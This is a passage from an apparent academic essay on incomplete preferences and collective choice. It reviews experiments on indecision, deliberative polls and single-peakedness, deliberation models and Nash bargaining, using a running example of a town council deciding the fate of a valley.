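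On standard theories with complete preferences, a person can be indifferent at most once. If Urn B ties with a 45% chance of winning, it cannot also tie with a 50% chance, because 50% is better. This is the small-improvement argument with bets in place of careers. Yet 48% of the 35 people in the main analysis chose the random device at least twice. The analysis excluded 20 others who had made obviously bad choices, such as turning down a certain €15, but including them gave similar results. Carelessness is an unlikely explanation, because when a sure €7.50 replaced Urn B for a different group, 90% of those analysed used the device at most once.

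Some people may like to randomise, perhaps as a hedge against the unknown urn. Cettolin and Riedl (2019) added an experiment to the published version, *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, to distinguish this from gaps in people's rankings. Of the people who showed the original pattern, about half behaved as if they had gaps and a third as if they liked randomising, while the rest fitted both explanations. Gaps therefore better explain the choices of roughly a quarter of all participants.

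That separation relies on how much people would pay to randomise. *Difficult Decisions* (Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill, 2025) uses a test that needs weaker assumptions. Participants bet on which of two shapes is larger. For each bet, they say what chance of winning the same prize in a lottery would be just as good, and they may give a range. If the lottery's chance of winning falls within that range, a coin toss decides whether they get the bet or the lottery.

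Suppose someone gives a range of 45% to 55% for both bets and is offered a lottery with a 52% chance of winning. She agrees to swap the lottery for a coin toss between it and the left-hand bet, and does the same with the right-hand bet. If she were hedging, she would like an even mix of these two coin tosses at least as much as the lottery. But exactly one of the two bets must win, so the mix has a 51% chance of winning, and nobody who wants the prize prefers 51% to 52%. A gap in her ranking can therefore explain her answers, while hedging cannot.

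Halevy and colleagues find that many choices fit the standard theory, in which people assign a single probability to each event. The choices that do not fit are often incompatible even with a very broad class of complete preferences. This is strong evidence that people's rankings have gaps, but only gaps that arise from missing information. Everyone in the experiment wants to bet on the larger shape, and they could find out which it is with a ruler. Opening Urn B would likewise settle most of the difficulty in Maastricht. These participants are more like a councillor waiting for the geological survey than one who has read it and still cannot weigh water against graves.

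### Saying "I don't know" and putting off the choice

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, asked 639 online participants to compare gambles that paid different amounts depending on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. For each pair, participants could rank either gamble higher, rank them equally, or say that they did not know how they ranked the two. An algorithm used the answers to predict which of two other gambles each person would prefer, and paid them accordingly. It ignored the "don't know" answers, so people had a reason to choose that option when they were unsure.

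Thirty-nine percent of participants said at least once that they did not know, but this happened in only about 3% of all comparisons. Participants seem to have distinguished gaps in their rankings from ties. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they did not know. They also tended to report ties when the gambles were similar and to say they did not know when the gambles were very different.

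Uncertainty about the odds explains little of this. Among participants who were sure how likely a verb was, 36% still used "don't know", as did 37% of a new group who knew the exact odds. These people were apparently unsure how much risk they wanted to take, which is closer to a conflict of values than uncertainty about a shape. But someone who had a complete ranking and had not yet worked it out could give the same answer. When Nielsen and Rigotti hid some of the payoffs from another 200 people and wrote others as needlessly complicated sums, 76% said "don't know" at least once. In those questions, people often gave that answer because information was missing.

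The main participants also compared the same gambles without the options of a tie or "don't know". They reversed 14% of the strict preferences they had stated when those options were available. If every reversal reveals a hidden gap in someone's ranking, 98% of participants had gaps. People reversed most often on the questions where others most often said "don't know", which supports this reading. However, even people with complete rankings might make more mistakes on difficult questions. Perfect consistency is also rare. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed a set of investment choices in which only 20 of 154 people chose exactly as a single stable ranking would require. The 39% figure is therefore more informative than the 98%.

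Even direct questions about indecision give very different results depending on what happens when people say they are unsure. Nielsen and Rigotti review two earlier designs. In one, if people said "I do not know", the experimenter chose, and about 10% of people showed indecision. In the other, people could say they were unsure but still had to give a final answer, which determined their payment, and 87% said they were unsure at least once.

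Putting off a choice can also be a sign of a gap in someone's ranking. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2022) showed people menus of two to five headsets. One group always had to choose, while the other could wait at a possible cost of £1 or 50p. People contradicted themselves if they chose one headset over another from one menu and did the reverse from a different menu. According to the *Supplement to “Choice, deferral, and consistency”* (2022), 72% of the 215 people who could wait never did this, compared with 56% of the 130 who always had to choose.

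We would expect this result if some people have gaps in their rankings and fill them haphazardly when forced to choose. Part of the difference in consistency may arise because someone who waits makes fewer choices that could conflict, although the unforced choices were generally more consistent on several other measures too. In one of the experiments, people could also try the headsets before their final choice, so they may have waited in order to learn more about them. Costa-Gomes and colleagues acknowledge that deferral alone is not enough to identify a gap.

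Price also affects whether people defer a choice. *The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (2026) reports an experiment on privacy choices in which about 22% of participants put off their decision under the ordinary terms, and about 61% did when choosing immediately carried a small cost. A small fee would not normally create a gap in people's views about privacy.

### The small-improvement argument with ordinary respondents

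Philosophers had long relied on their own judgements about the lawyer and the clarinettist. In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) asked 99 people online about a similar case, involving a lawyer and an artist. Of these, 42 said that a successful legal career was neither better nor worse than a successful career as an artist. When the legal career came with two extra holidays, 33 of the 42 still said so. When the comparison was between two law firms, only about one in ten of those who were undecided at first stayed undecided after the extra holidays were added.

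People therefore treat hard choices differently from ties. But the argument for a gap also requires that the improved legal career be better than the original one, and only 20 of the 33 accepted this premise. So about a fifth of the original 99 accepted all the premises. In a choice between going out with friends and doing sport, about 17 of 105 did. A partial ordering with a gap fits all these people's answers. Messerli and Reuter say that such people violate transitivity, but this is true only if their rankings are assumed to be complete.

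Thirteen people did not think extra holidays improved the same job. Reuter and Messerli (2017), in *How Not to Characterise a Hard Choice*, found the same thing when they asked people to name two countries they could not rank as places to live. Many were still undecided when one country came with an extra dollar a week. Of these, only 33% thought a year in that country was better with the dollar than without it, and 52% thought so for a stay of 25 years. With about 40 people in each group, this difference could be due to chance. But when the researchers asked other people only about a small discount on a drink, an event or a course, between 85% and 91% thought the discounted option was better.

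This fits Dorr and colleagues' point about shifting levels of detail, because someone who says "neither is better" may only mean that the difference is not worth bothering about. We cannot tell from the studies how many of the 20 who accepted all the premises had changed their level of detail partway through.

Messerli and Reuter also tried to test whether options in hard cases are comparable at all. They asked 71 people who could not rank law and architecture how many extra days of holiday would settle their choice, and the average answer was about nine. People who cared more about holidays did not ask for noticeably fewer. The researchers take this as evidence that the careers were roughly comparable all along. The evidence is weak because the sample was small and because options that are not comparable can become so when one of them improves enough.

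Another proposed test is whether people would toss a coin to decide. Chang thinks a coin toss can properly settle a tie but not a hard choice. Reuter and Messerli found no significant difference in how willing people were to toss a coin for ties and for hard choices. The stakes mattered more, with 75% accepting a coin toss for one year abroad and 50% for 25 years. These answers do not refute Chang's claim, which is about what people should do, but they make a councillor's refusal to toss a coin poor evidence of a gap.

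### Values people say they will not trade

None of these experiments asked people to trade something they consider sacred for money, which the psychologist Philip Tetlock calls a taboo trade-off. In a 2000 study by Tetlock and his colleagues, participants read about a hospital administrator who could pay for a child's life-saving operation or spend the money on other hospital needs. They thought less of an administrator who took a long time to decide than of one who decided quickly, even if he saved the child. When he had to choose which of two children to save, participants thought more of him if he took longer.

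This supports Raz's observation that people can regard the act of comparing as an offence in itself. It also gives a councillor a reason to refuse in public to weigh graves against water, whatever she thinks in private. Outrage does not imply a gap in a person's ranking, since most people who condemn the administrator for hesitating very clearly rank the child above the money.

Jonathan Baron and Mark Spranca use the term *protected values* for values that people say they would not trade for any benefit. In *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* (2000), Baron and Sarah Leshner found that many of these refusals weaken when people consider concrete cases. Some respondents gave up an absolute rule after trying to think of a benefit large enough to justify an exception. People were also more willing to accept a trade-off when the harm was small or unlikely. A councillor who says that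 no amount of water could justify disturbing a grave might agree to move one grave to keep the town from running out of drinking water.

She may have changed her position because she had never thought about such cases, or because she gave in to persistent questioning. Neither explanation shows that there was a gap in her ranking. Her absolute rule was already a ranking, and her new position may be another one with a less extreme exchange rate. To test for a gap, an experimenter would have to look for reservoirs that she could not rank against the graves and then improve them slightly.

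### From money to moral values

The more direct methods suggest that perhaps between a quarter and two fifths of people leave some pairs of options unranked, even when only money is at stake. They leave few pairs unranked, but these can add up across a group. If each of ten councillors independently left 3% of pairs unranked, about 26% of pairs would be unranked by at least one of them. Under the unanimity rule, the council could not rank any of those pairs.

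Moral choices probably produce more gaps in people's rankings than money gambles do. People said "don't know" more often when the gambles were further apart, even though gambles pay out in a common unit, and a reservoir and a burial ground differ in far more ways. But some people have firm moral principles that let them decide immediately, and others may refuse to answer in protest. The 3% figure therefore cannot be used as an estimate for the valley. The career studies are only a little closer to the valley's case, since they asked about imaginary choices and private lives.

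Research on moral choices, such as who should receive a kidney, has found that people's answers to paired comparisons can be unstable and that people often lack confidence in them. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) models how this could happen. In the model, each person has several priorities, and each priority gives a complete ranking of the options. Someone deciding whether a runaway trolley should spare her mother or a thousand strangers may be torn between loyalty to her family and saving more lives. If the choice is between an old sandwich and a plastic bag, she has no reason to care which is spared. If she has to pick one option each time, her answers don't show whether she was torn or indifferent. In simulations, letting people report indecision considerably reduced the number of questions needed to learn their preferences. But the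 simulations assume that people have such conflicts, so they cannot show how common the conflicts are.

Flanigan and Si also show that people can appear inconsistent without any gap in their rankings. Some priorities apply to a whole set of decisions, such as a wish not to impose harm disproportionately on one group. A councillor who wants the town's districts to share the burden of new building might favour the reservoir if the last project fell on another district, and the burial ground if it fell on the families whose graves are in the valley. Asked only about the valley, she might give different answers on different days or say that she does not know, even though she could rank every complete building plan for the town.

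## Deliberation as a substitute for voting

A councillor who answers "I don't know" on a questionnaire might answer differently after a weekend discussing the valley with her colleagues. Supporters of deliberation expect different things from such a weekend. Some expect everyone to reach the same ranking, which would make a vote a formality. Others expect people to keep disagreeing about the ranking but to agree on what the issue is, so that a vote gives a coherent result. Still others think discussion can create new reasons, which can settle comparisons that people's existing values leave open.

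### Agreement on the answer

In 1986 the political theorist Jon Elster described the view that rational discussion tends to make preferences unanimous, which leaves no differing preferences to combine. *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy* (List, Luskin and colleagues, 2013) calls this idea naive, and the paper's data support that judgment.

The data come from nine deliberative polls. In a deliberative poll, researchers interview a random sample of the public, send them balanced briefing papers and bring them together for a weekend. The participants alternate between small moderated groups and sessions with experts and policymakers, then answer the original questions again. The nine polls covered 13 issues, including energy policy in Texas, the future of the British monarchy and whether Australia should become a republic.

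List and colleagues measure agreement by squaring each option's share of first choices and adding the results. The total is roughly the chance that two randomly chosen participants have the same favourite. Agreement rose on only four of the 13 issues, and on average it fell by about five percentage points. In one Texas poll, 112 of the 156 people with a favourite initially chose the same option. After the weekend, the most popular option was the favourite of only 79 out of 225.

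These figures are also evidence against the fear that people in such groups simply conform. But the moderators had instructions not to push for consensus, and a council meeting may have no neutral moderator. Participants' views also sometimes converged. In the Australian poll, the number whose first choice was a president appointed by parliament rose from 69 to 209, out of about 330.

People can also reach the same ranking for different reasons. Ottonelli and Porello (2012), in *On the elusive notion of meta-agreement*, give the example of gender quotas, which various kinds of feminists and liberals have supported in the name of equality while meaning quite different things by it. Likewise, one councillor might protect the burial ground for the sake of the dead and another because it costs the least. This suits people with plural values, since nobody has to adopt anyone else's. But everyone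 still needs a ranking, and under the unanimity rule, a pair stays open for the council if even one member leaves it open.

### Agreement on the question

Dryzek and List (2003), in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy*, argue that deliberation can help voting to work even when people don't all want the same thing. List (2002), in *Two Concepts of Agreement*, distinguishes agreement on the substance of a decision from *meta-agreement*. People are in meta-agreement when they agree on what an issue is about, even if they want opposite outcomes.

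List and colleagues explain the process with an example from energy policy. People first come to see the issue as a trade-off between cost and the environment. They then learn that coal is cheap but dirty, gas is cleaner but costs more, and wind is the cleanest and most expensive. Finally, each person picks a favourite and likes the other options less the further they are from it on the line from coal to wind. Someone who cares most about the environment would rank wind first, gas second and coal last. Nobody who thinks this way would put gas last, so the rankings are single-peaked.

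The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that majority voting among an odd number of people with single-peaked rankings never produces a cycle. If we arrange the voters along the line by their favourites, the middle voter's favourite beats every other option. Hervé Moulin showed in 1980 that voters under such a rule also have nothing to gain by misreporting their rankings.

With three options and no ties, rankings are single-peaked whenever at least one option is nobody's last choice. That option goes in the middle of the line. The rankings of the three councillors whose majorities form a cycle are not single-peaked, because each option is last for one of them.

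Suppose the councillors discuss the valley and decide that the choice is between water and farming. The reservoir provides the most water but ends farming in the valley. The farmland produces the most food, but its fertiliser runs into the river. The burial ground is in between, since the river stays clean and sheep can graze around the graves. Councillor 3 ranked the farmland first, the reservoir second and the burial ground last. She notices that her second choice is the option furthest from her first, so she moves the burial ground to second place. The burial ground then beats the reservoir with the votes of Councillors 2 and 3, and the farmland with those of Councillors 1 and 2.

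But the council could have come to see the valley in other ways, and each of them would also have ended the cycle.

| What the council thinks the issue is | Order of the options | Who changes her ranking | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water against farming in the valley | Reservoir, burial ground, farmland | Councillor 3, from C–A–B to C–B–A | Burial ground |
| How much the graves are disturbed | Reservoir, farmland, burial ground | Councillor 1, from A–B–C to A–C–B | Farmland |
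| How much food the region grows | Burial ground, reservoir, farmland | Councillor 2, from B–C–A to B–A–C | Reservoir |

The option in the middle wins. When the council voted in stages, whoever set the order of the votes could choose the outcome. Now a councillor can do the same by convincing the others of what the decision is about. This is harder than setting the agenda, which a chair can do without convincing anyone. But a coherent majority after deliberation may still depend as much on how the council framed the issue as on what its members wanted at the start.

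### Meta-agreement when rankings have gaps

Black's theorem assumes that everyone has a complete ranking. Suppose instead that each of three councillors will make only one comparison. The first ranks the reservoir above the burial ground, the second ranks the burial ground above the farmland, and the third ranks the farmland above the reservoir. They all agree that the options form a line with the burial ground in the middle, and each comparison fits some single-peaked ranking on that line. Yet if the clerk counts the comparisons, each passes by one vote to none, and together they form a cycle.

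The clerk could try to complete the rankings using the agreed line. The first councillor's ranking can then only be A–B–C. The second could have A–B–C, B–A–C or B–C–A, and the third B–C–A or C–B–A. The farmland doesn't win in any of the six combinations, so agreeing on the line has at least eliminated one option. The reservoir wins if the second councillor ranks it above the burial ground, and otherwise the burial ground wins, so the decision depends on a comparison that she has declined to make.

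She may only need more time, in which case further discussion could help. If she has a real gap, the clerk has no correct way to fill it. The problem already arises in the energy example, where each person must finally pick a favourite point on the line between cheap and clean. Someone who can't weigh cost against the environment may understand the trade-off perfectly and still have no favourite. People can learn from meta-agreement which values they need to weigh, but Black's theorem applies only after they have weighed them.

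Rafiee Rad and Roy (2021), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation*, point out that rankings that allow ties need a different condition, called single-plateauedness, which roughly lets several neighbouring options share the top place. They argue that the usual explanation of how meta-agreement leads to single-peaked rankings doesn't carry over to single-plateaued ones.

### When people agree only on the words

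Ottonelli and Porello accept that full meta-agreement would make voting coherent. They object that reaching it requires much more than it seems to, and may be harder than agreeing on a ranking.

If everyone thought that water was the only issue and agreed on which option supplied the most, they would all rank the options the same way. A line that allows disagreement therefore needs a value at each end, such as productivity and fairness. People must also see the two values as opposites, so that any option that does better on one does worse on the other. Many pairs of values don't conflict in this way. A councillor may think that the burial ground is better than the farmland both for the water supply and for respecting the dead, so she can't treat water and respect as opposite ends of one line.

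People also have to mean the same thing by the words they use. Suppose all three councillors say the decision is about respect for the dead. Councillor 1 thinks respect means moving the graves, with a proper ceremony, to a place families can easily visit, and that ploughing over them would be the worst insult. She ranks the reservoir first, the burial ground second and the farmland last. Councillor 2 thinks the dead should stay where they are, under a field if necessary but never under water. Councillor 3 thinks the dead were farmers who would want the valley to stay useful and would hate to see it fenced off. Their rankings are A–B–C, B–C–A and C–A–B, which is the original cycle, because they disagree about the thick value that "respect" refers to.

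Ottonelli and Porello think much of politics is like this. A conservative, a libertarian and a feminist may all defend gender equality but disagree about whether mandatory maternity leave promotes it. Ottonelli and Porello add that people who share a goal often disagree about the facts, such as which policy would achieve it. People must agree on those facts too if they are to put the options in the same places on the line.

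Reducing a dispute to one line can also make it more polarised, because it turns values that are merely different into opposing sides. It may also leave some values out. When the council treats the valley as a choice between water and farming, the burial ground wins as a compromise between the two, and the council no longer considers the town's duty to the dead. A councillor who ranks the burial ground first because of that duty gets the result she wanted, but the council has not accepted her reason.

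Some reasonable people don't fit on the line even when they agree about everything else. The economist Jonathan Aldred gave the example of someone who likes very long or very short hair but nothing in between. A councillor might similarly want a large dam or no dam at all, because a small one would flood the graves and supply very little water. A defender of meta-agreement can answer that the councillor is judging the options on some other dimension. That seems right, but then the council doesn't have meta-agreement, even though it would have seemed to until she filled in her ballot.

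The objection is a strong reason not to expect full meta-agreement from people with thick values. Black's theorem still holds, because it applies to single-peaked rankings however people arrive at them. Discussion might also bring people somewhat closer to arranging the options along the same line, which may be enough to make cycles unlikely.

### What happened in deliberative polls

List and colleagues tested this by finding, for each issue, the line that fitted the most people, and calculating the proportion of people whose rankings were single-peaked on it. They call this proportion *proximity to single-peakedness*. For the three councillors in the cycle it is two thirds, because any two of their rankings fit some line. This is the lowest possible value for three options when nobody ranks options as tied. For four options the minimum is one third.

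On average, the proportion rose by 10 percentage points over the weekend. The size of the change depended on how much public attention the issue had already received and how much participants knew at the end.

| Earlier public attention | Issues | Average before | Average after | Change among the better informed | Change among the less informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7 | 48.6% | 62.7% | +20.9 points | +13.3 points |
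| Moderate | 3 | 30.8% | 42.4% | +13.0 points | +10.3 points |
| High | 3 | 75.1% | 74.5% | +8.1 points | −10.6 points |

(The last two columns cover only four of the seven low-attention issues, because the other polls didn't ask enough factual questions.)

The biggest increase was in New Haven, Connecticut, where participants considered how far neighbouring towns should share their property taxes. The options had a natural order, from full local control to compulsory sharing, and the proportion rose from 52% to 80%. In an experiment that same weekend, half of the participants discussed tax sharing first and the local airport second, while the rest did the reverse. In each group, all or most of the increase on tax sharing came while that group was discussing it. This is good evidence that the discussions had an effect, and not just the briefing papers.

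The increase might have come from people copying the positions of politicians they liked, since politicians' own rankings tend to fit a line. List and colleagues reply that the increase was larger among people who ended up better informed, which suggests that learning contributed to it. This reply is reasonable but not conclusive, because people who score well on a quiz about politics may also be better at recognising which position belongs to their side.

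In three of the Texas polls, part of the increase may have come from people completing their rankings. List and colleagues count a ranking as single-peaked only if the person has a favourite. In the poll for the electricity company SWEPCO, 149 of the 232 participants had a favourite on energy policy before the weekend, compared with 224 afterwards. Among those who had one, the proportion with single-peaked rankings fell from about 63% to 58%, with similar small declines in the other two polls. The weekend seems to have helped participants in these polls choose a favourite more than it helped them see the issue in the same way. We can't tell from the surveys whether those without a favourite had started with ties, gaps or no opinion. On seven of the other ten issues, the proportion rose even among people who had a favourite, including from about 57% to 82% for tax sharing.

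Before the discussions began, each of the 13 issues already had an option that won or tied against every other in a majority vote, so none had a cycle that needed fixing. On eight issues, a different option held that position afterwards. The polls therefore show that deliberation can make cycles less likely and can change which option wins, but they don't show that it can resolve a cycle a group already has.

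Riker, though pessimistic about democracy, conceded in 1982 that discussion could give voters a common view of an issue, but he expected this only for issues of minor importance. List and colleagues answer that an issue can be important without having had much attention, as electricity supply in Texas was. This is fair, but a plan to flood a burial ground is likely to attract a lot of attention long before anyone organises a weekend of discussion. On the three issues that had already attracted a lot of attention, the better-informed participants moved closer to a common line and the less informed moved further away, so there was no overall gain.

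### A citizens' assembly that ended in ballots

Ireland's Citizens' Assembly took up abortion, which had divided the country for decades. Its 99 members, a cross-section of the public, spent five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017 on the article of the constitution that banned abortion in almost all cases. They heard from experts and campaigners, talked in small groups and then voted in a series of secret ballots.

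In the first ballot of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly on abortion, 87% voted against keeping the constitution's article on abortion as it was. In the second, 56% voted to replace or amend the article instead of deleting it. Later, 64% voted to recommend that abortion be lawful without restrictions on the reasons for it. In a referendum in May 2018, 66% of voters approved removing the constitutional ban.

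The first two ballots involved three options that fall naturally on a line, from keeping the article to replacing it to deleting it. The middle option won, as we would expect if most members saw the options that way. But the ballots asked members for choices rather than full rankings, so we can't confirm from the results that they did. The assembly is often cited as a success for deliberation, and it may well have changed what Irish politicians thought the public would accept. But the members didn't reach consensus, and they needed votes to turn five weekends of discussion into recommendations.

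### Simulated discussions

Field studies can't easily separate the effect of good arguments from that of social pressure, so some researchers have turned to simulations. Rafiee Rad and Roy built a model of people who discuss three options. *Anchoring as a Structural Bias of Deliberation*, by Rafiee Rad, Braun and Roy, uses a version with groups of 3 to 99 people. Each simulated person starts with one of the 13 possible rankings, chosen at random. They take turns announcing their rankings, and after each announcement the others move towards the speaker's ranking. How far they move depends on the weight they give the speaker compared with themselves.

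Suppose Councillor 2 announces her ranking, B–C–A, and Councillor 3, whose ranking is C–A–B, gives it the same weight as her own. The two agree about C and A but disagree about the other two pairs. The ranking halfway between theirs, by one of the model's distance measures, is C–B–A, so Councillor 3 moves to it. She made the same change, which ended the cycle, when the council agreed that the issue was water against farming, but here she makes it only to meet Councillor 2 halfway, without considering what the issue is.

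In these simulations, discussion usually brings groups closer to single-plateaued rankings. But Rafiee Rad and Roy find that when people are strongly biased towards their own opinions, discussion tends to create incoherent group preferences instead of removing them. Both results hold whether or not the group reaches meta-agreement. The results suggest that discussion could do harm in a council whose members barely listen to each other, although we can't learn from a simulation how common such councils are.

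The order of speakers matters too. In groups of three, the final ranking was at least as close to the first speaker's original ranking as to anyone else's 54% of the time. For someone who neither spoke first nor carried the most weight, the figure was 25%. In groups of 26 or more, the figures were about 36% and 8%. In groups of three, having the most weight was a bigger advantage than speaking first, but the benefit soon disappeared as groups got larger.

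In groups of 23 or more, if the person with the most weight also spoke first, the group always ended up with exactly her original ranking, much as if she were Arrow's dictator. This is partly because the model assigns weights at random between 0 and 1. In a group that large the highest weight is usually above 0.9, so the listeners adopt her ranking almost at once and nobody is left to argue for another. Real people are more stubborn, but Rafiee Rad and colleagues find that the groups in which early speakers had more influence also tended to move closer to single-plateaued rankings. A more coherent group has therefore not necessarily understood the issue better. A moderator, human or AI, could reduce the first speaker's advantage by having people write down their views before anyone speaks.

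Sahrani (2025), in *Modelling Meta-Agreement through Deliberation*, repeats some of this work and objects that the model leaves out meta-agreement because people exchange only rankings. In Sahrani's model, people also discuss where each candidate stands on several policies and average their views with those of people they trust. Adding meta-agreement to this model reduces cycles and makes rankings more single-peaked. Sahrani also proves that people can sometimes gain by misrepresenting their views during discussion. So even if single-peaked rankings would make the final vote honest, a councillor may have reason to mislead her colleagues beforehand.

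Sahrani compared the model with data from America in One Room, a large deliberative poll of American voters. The model predicted people's changes of opinion better when trust depended on what Sahrani calls ego than when it depended on knowledge. This is discouraging for anyone who hopes the best-informed participant will persuade the others, but it comes from fitting one model to one event.

### Creating new reasons

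Meta-agreement can't help a councillor who understands the trade-off between water and graves but has no way to weigh one against the other. Some philosophers think a council in this position can create a reason that settles the matter.

Herlitz (2023), in *Toward a Hybrid Theory of How to Allocate Health-related Resources*, applies this idea to healthcare. One plan produces 30,000 years of healthy life and scores 0.5 for meeting the most serious needs, on a scale from 0 to 1. Another produces 20,000 years and scores 0.7. Herlitz uses the small-improvement argument to conclude that neither plan is better and that the two are not equally good. Society can still use the two values to eliminate any plan that does worse than another on both measures. To choose among the rest, it needs a different kind of reason, based on its commitments about what sort of society it wants to be.

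A person torn between two careers can do something similar. If she commits herself to music, she gains a reason to practise the clarinet. Herlitz argues that values come first and that commitments may decide only what the values leave open, so a town could not commit itself to a dam that was worse in every respect than another.

Herlitz and Sadek (2021), in *Social Choice, Nondeterminacy, and Public Reasoning*, propose using public deliberation to produce these reasons. Independent criteria, such as giving priority to the worst off, first rule out the bad options. Citizens then reason together about how to rank the rest. This gives weight to the attitudes of the people affected without letting those attitudes override the criteria.

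The proposal has an advantage over filling gaps from a fixed list or by drawing lots. Arrow's independence condition applies to rules that use only the members' rankings. If the councillors decide that theirs is a town that keeps its promises to the dead, they are using a reason that the rankings don't contain. That reason also has some connection to the choice, unlike a random order.

However, the council has to adopt the commitment as a group, and its members may disagree about that too. Moen explains in *Collectivizing Public Reason* how votes on reasons can go wrong. The table applies the problem to the valley.

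| | The town owes it to the families to leave the graves alone | If it does, it should protect the burial ground | The town should protect the burial ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Councillor 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Councillor 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Councillor 3 | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each councillor is consistent, but a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the conclusion that follows from them. If the council votes on the reasons, it protects the burial ground even though two of its three members oppose this. If it votes only on the decision, it rejects protection while accepting what looks like a decisive argument for it.

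People can unanimously support a decision without sharing a reason for it. In another of Moen's examples, three regions of Belgium all support a new currency, one because of lower transaction costs, another because of inflation and the third because of interest rates, but two of the three regions reject each reason. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved more generally in 2002 that no procedure can accept every consistent set of judgements, give everyone equal weight, treat each statement separately and in the same way, and always reach a complete and consistent result.

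Moen nevertheless thinks that groups should try to agree on their reasons, because trying gives members an incentive to share what they know and leads to decisions that more of them can accept. This is a good argument for discussing reasons before a vote, but it doesn't show that reasons could replace the vote, since a group that disagrees about its reasons faces a problem much like the one Arrow found for rankings.

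### Voting when reasons run out

*Aggregating out of indeterminacy* (Kogelmann, 2017) starts from a similar problem and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. Public reason liberals hold that laws must be justifiable to everyone who has to obey them. When people's values are very diverse, this requirement often leaves several acceptable laws and no way to choose between them. Kogelmann argues that social choice theory solves this problem, because a voting procedure can pick from the laws that remain after public justification has narrowed the list.

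Both sides therefore use shared criteria to eliminate options first, but disagree about what should happen next. Herlitz and Sadek want more reasoning, because they think the criteria alone are not enough for a reasonable choice. Kogelmann thinks a suitable procedure can settle the choice legitimately without further agreement.

More reasoning carries a risk that a procedure does not. *Public Reason's Chaos Theorem*, another of Kogelmann's papers, points out that when public reasons don't settle an issue, people can find respectable arguments for whatever is in their own interests. For example, a councillor whose brother builds dams can sound sincere when arguing that a dam is needed to prevent water shortages. Self-interested arguments are hardest to detect in these unsettled cases, which are also where new reasons would be most useful. The paper also proves that no way of organising the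 deliberation could always give people an incentive to argue only for what they think justice favours.

Many liberals require public reasons only for a society's basic institutions and let fair procedures settle ordinary laws. Kugelberg (2021), in *Social choice problems with public reason proceduralism*, argues that this exposes ordinary laws to the known problems of social choice, and that requiring public reasons for them too could order people's preferences in a way that avoids those problems. This would work only if public reasons excluded enough rankings. It is unclear whether they would in the valley, where a councillor can give decent public reasons for all three rankings in the cycle.

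Kogelmann's solution works best if discussion has reduced the list to two options, because the council can then use majority voting without risking a cycle. If three options remain, cycles are possible again, and any voting rule the council chooses will break one of Arrow's conditions. But an imperfect rule is less of a problem for a group that considers all three options justifiable, since everyone can accept the result even if the wrong option wins.

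Voting also handles incomplete rankings better than the unanimity rule does. A councillor who can't rank the last two options can abstain, and the other councillors can still decide. If the council makes her vote anyway, her ballot may be no more stable than the forced choices in Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment.

The two approaches can also be combined, because a vote is one way for a group to make a commitment. Suppose the council protects the burial ground by two votes to one, and over the next ten years several families bury their parents there because of that decision. When the reservoir is proposed again, the council will have a reason to refuse it that did not exist before the first vote.

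## Bargaining as a substitute for voting

Councillors who disagree about the ranking, the reasons and even what the issue is about may still make a deal, because a deal requires only that everyone accept the same outcome, even if for different reasons. But anyone can refuse. Bargaining theorists call what each party gets if bargaining fails the *disagreement point*. Here, the disagreement point is that the valley remains farmland, assuming the land stays as it is until the council agrees on something else.

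For the three councillors whose majorities form a cycle, the disagreement point determines the outcome. Councillor 3 likes the current farmland best, so she rejects both alternatives. If the council had already approved the reservoir, Councillor 1 would block any change, and if it had already protected the burial ground, Councillor 2 would. Bargaining over these three options therefore ends the cycle by keeping the status quo. It can change the status quo only if there is another deal that everyone prefers, such as a lower dam, a payment or a package that includes other decisions.

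### The Nash solution

There may be several deals that both parties to a negotiation prefer to no deal. Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, proposed a rule for choosing among them. If u₁ and u₂ are the parties' utilities, and d₁ and d₂ are their utilities at the disagreement point, the *Nash solution* is the deal x that maximises the product of their gains:

(u₁(x) − d₁) × (u₂(x) − d₂).

In Nash's example, Bill and Jack can barter nine objects but have no money. Under the rule, Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat, and gets a pen, a toy and a knife. With the utilities Nash invented for them, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5, so the product is 60. If Bill kept the ball, he would gain 14 and Jack would gain 4, and the product would fall to 56. The sum of their gains would rise from 17 to 18, but that result depends on the units, as it did with the two friends choosing a holiday.

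Kıbrıs (2008), in *Cooperative Game Theoretical Approaches to Negotiation and Group Decision*, sets out the four axioms behind the rule in their modern form:

- Pareto optimality: the parties never settle on a deal if another one would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.
- Symmetry: if the possible gains look the same from both sides, both parties gain the same amount.
- Scale invariance: changing the unit or the zero of one party's utility does not change the deal.
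- Contraction independence: if the parties would choose a certain deal, and some of the other deals become unavailable, they still choose it.

Nash proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four. Scale invariance lets us set the disagreement point at (0, 0) and the deal with the largest product at (1, 1). No deal can have utilities that add up to more than 2, because a lottery between (1, 1) and a small chance of that deal would have a product above 1. So all the deals lie inside a symmetric region with the line u₁ + u₂ = 2 as its edge. If every point in that region were available, the parties would choose (1, 1) by Pareto optimality and symmetry. Contraction independence implies that they still choose (1, 1) when only the real deals are available.

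Nothing in this argument depends on whether Bill enjoys the pen more than Jack enjoys the book. A change in one party's unit multiplies every product by the same number, as it did with the two dam designs, so the rule needs no comparison of welfare between people. It avoids Arrow's impossibility partly by giving up his independence condition. Whether one deal ranks above another depends on a third outcome, the disagreement point, as well as on how the parties feel about the two deals. (Contraction independence also goes by the name "independence of irrelevant alternatives", but it concerns what happens when options disappear and is a different condition from Arrow's.)

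### What each person has to rank

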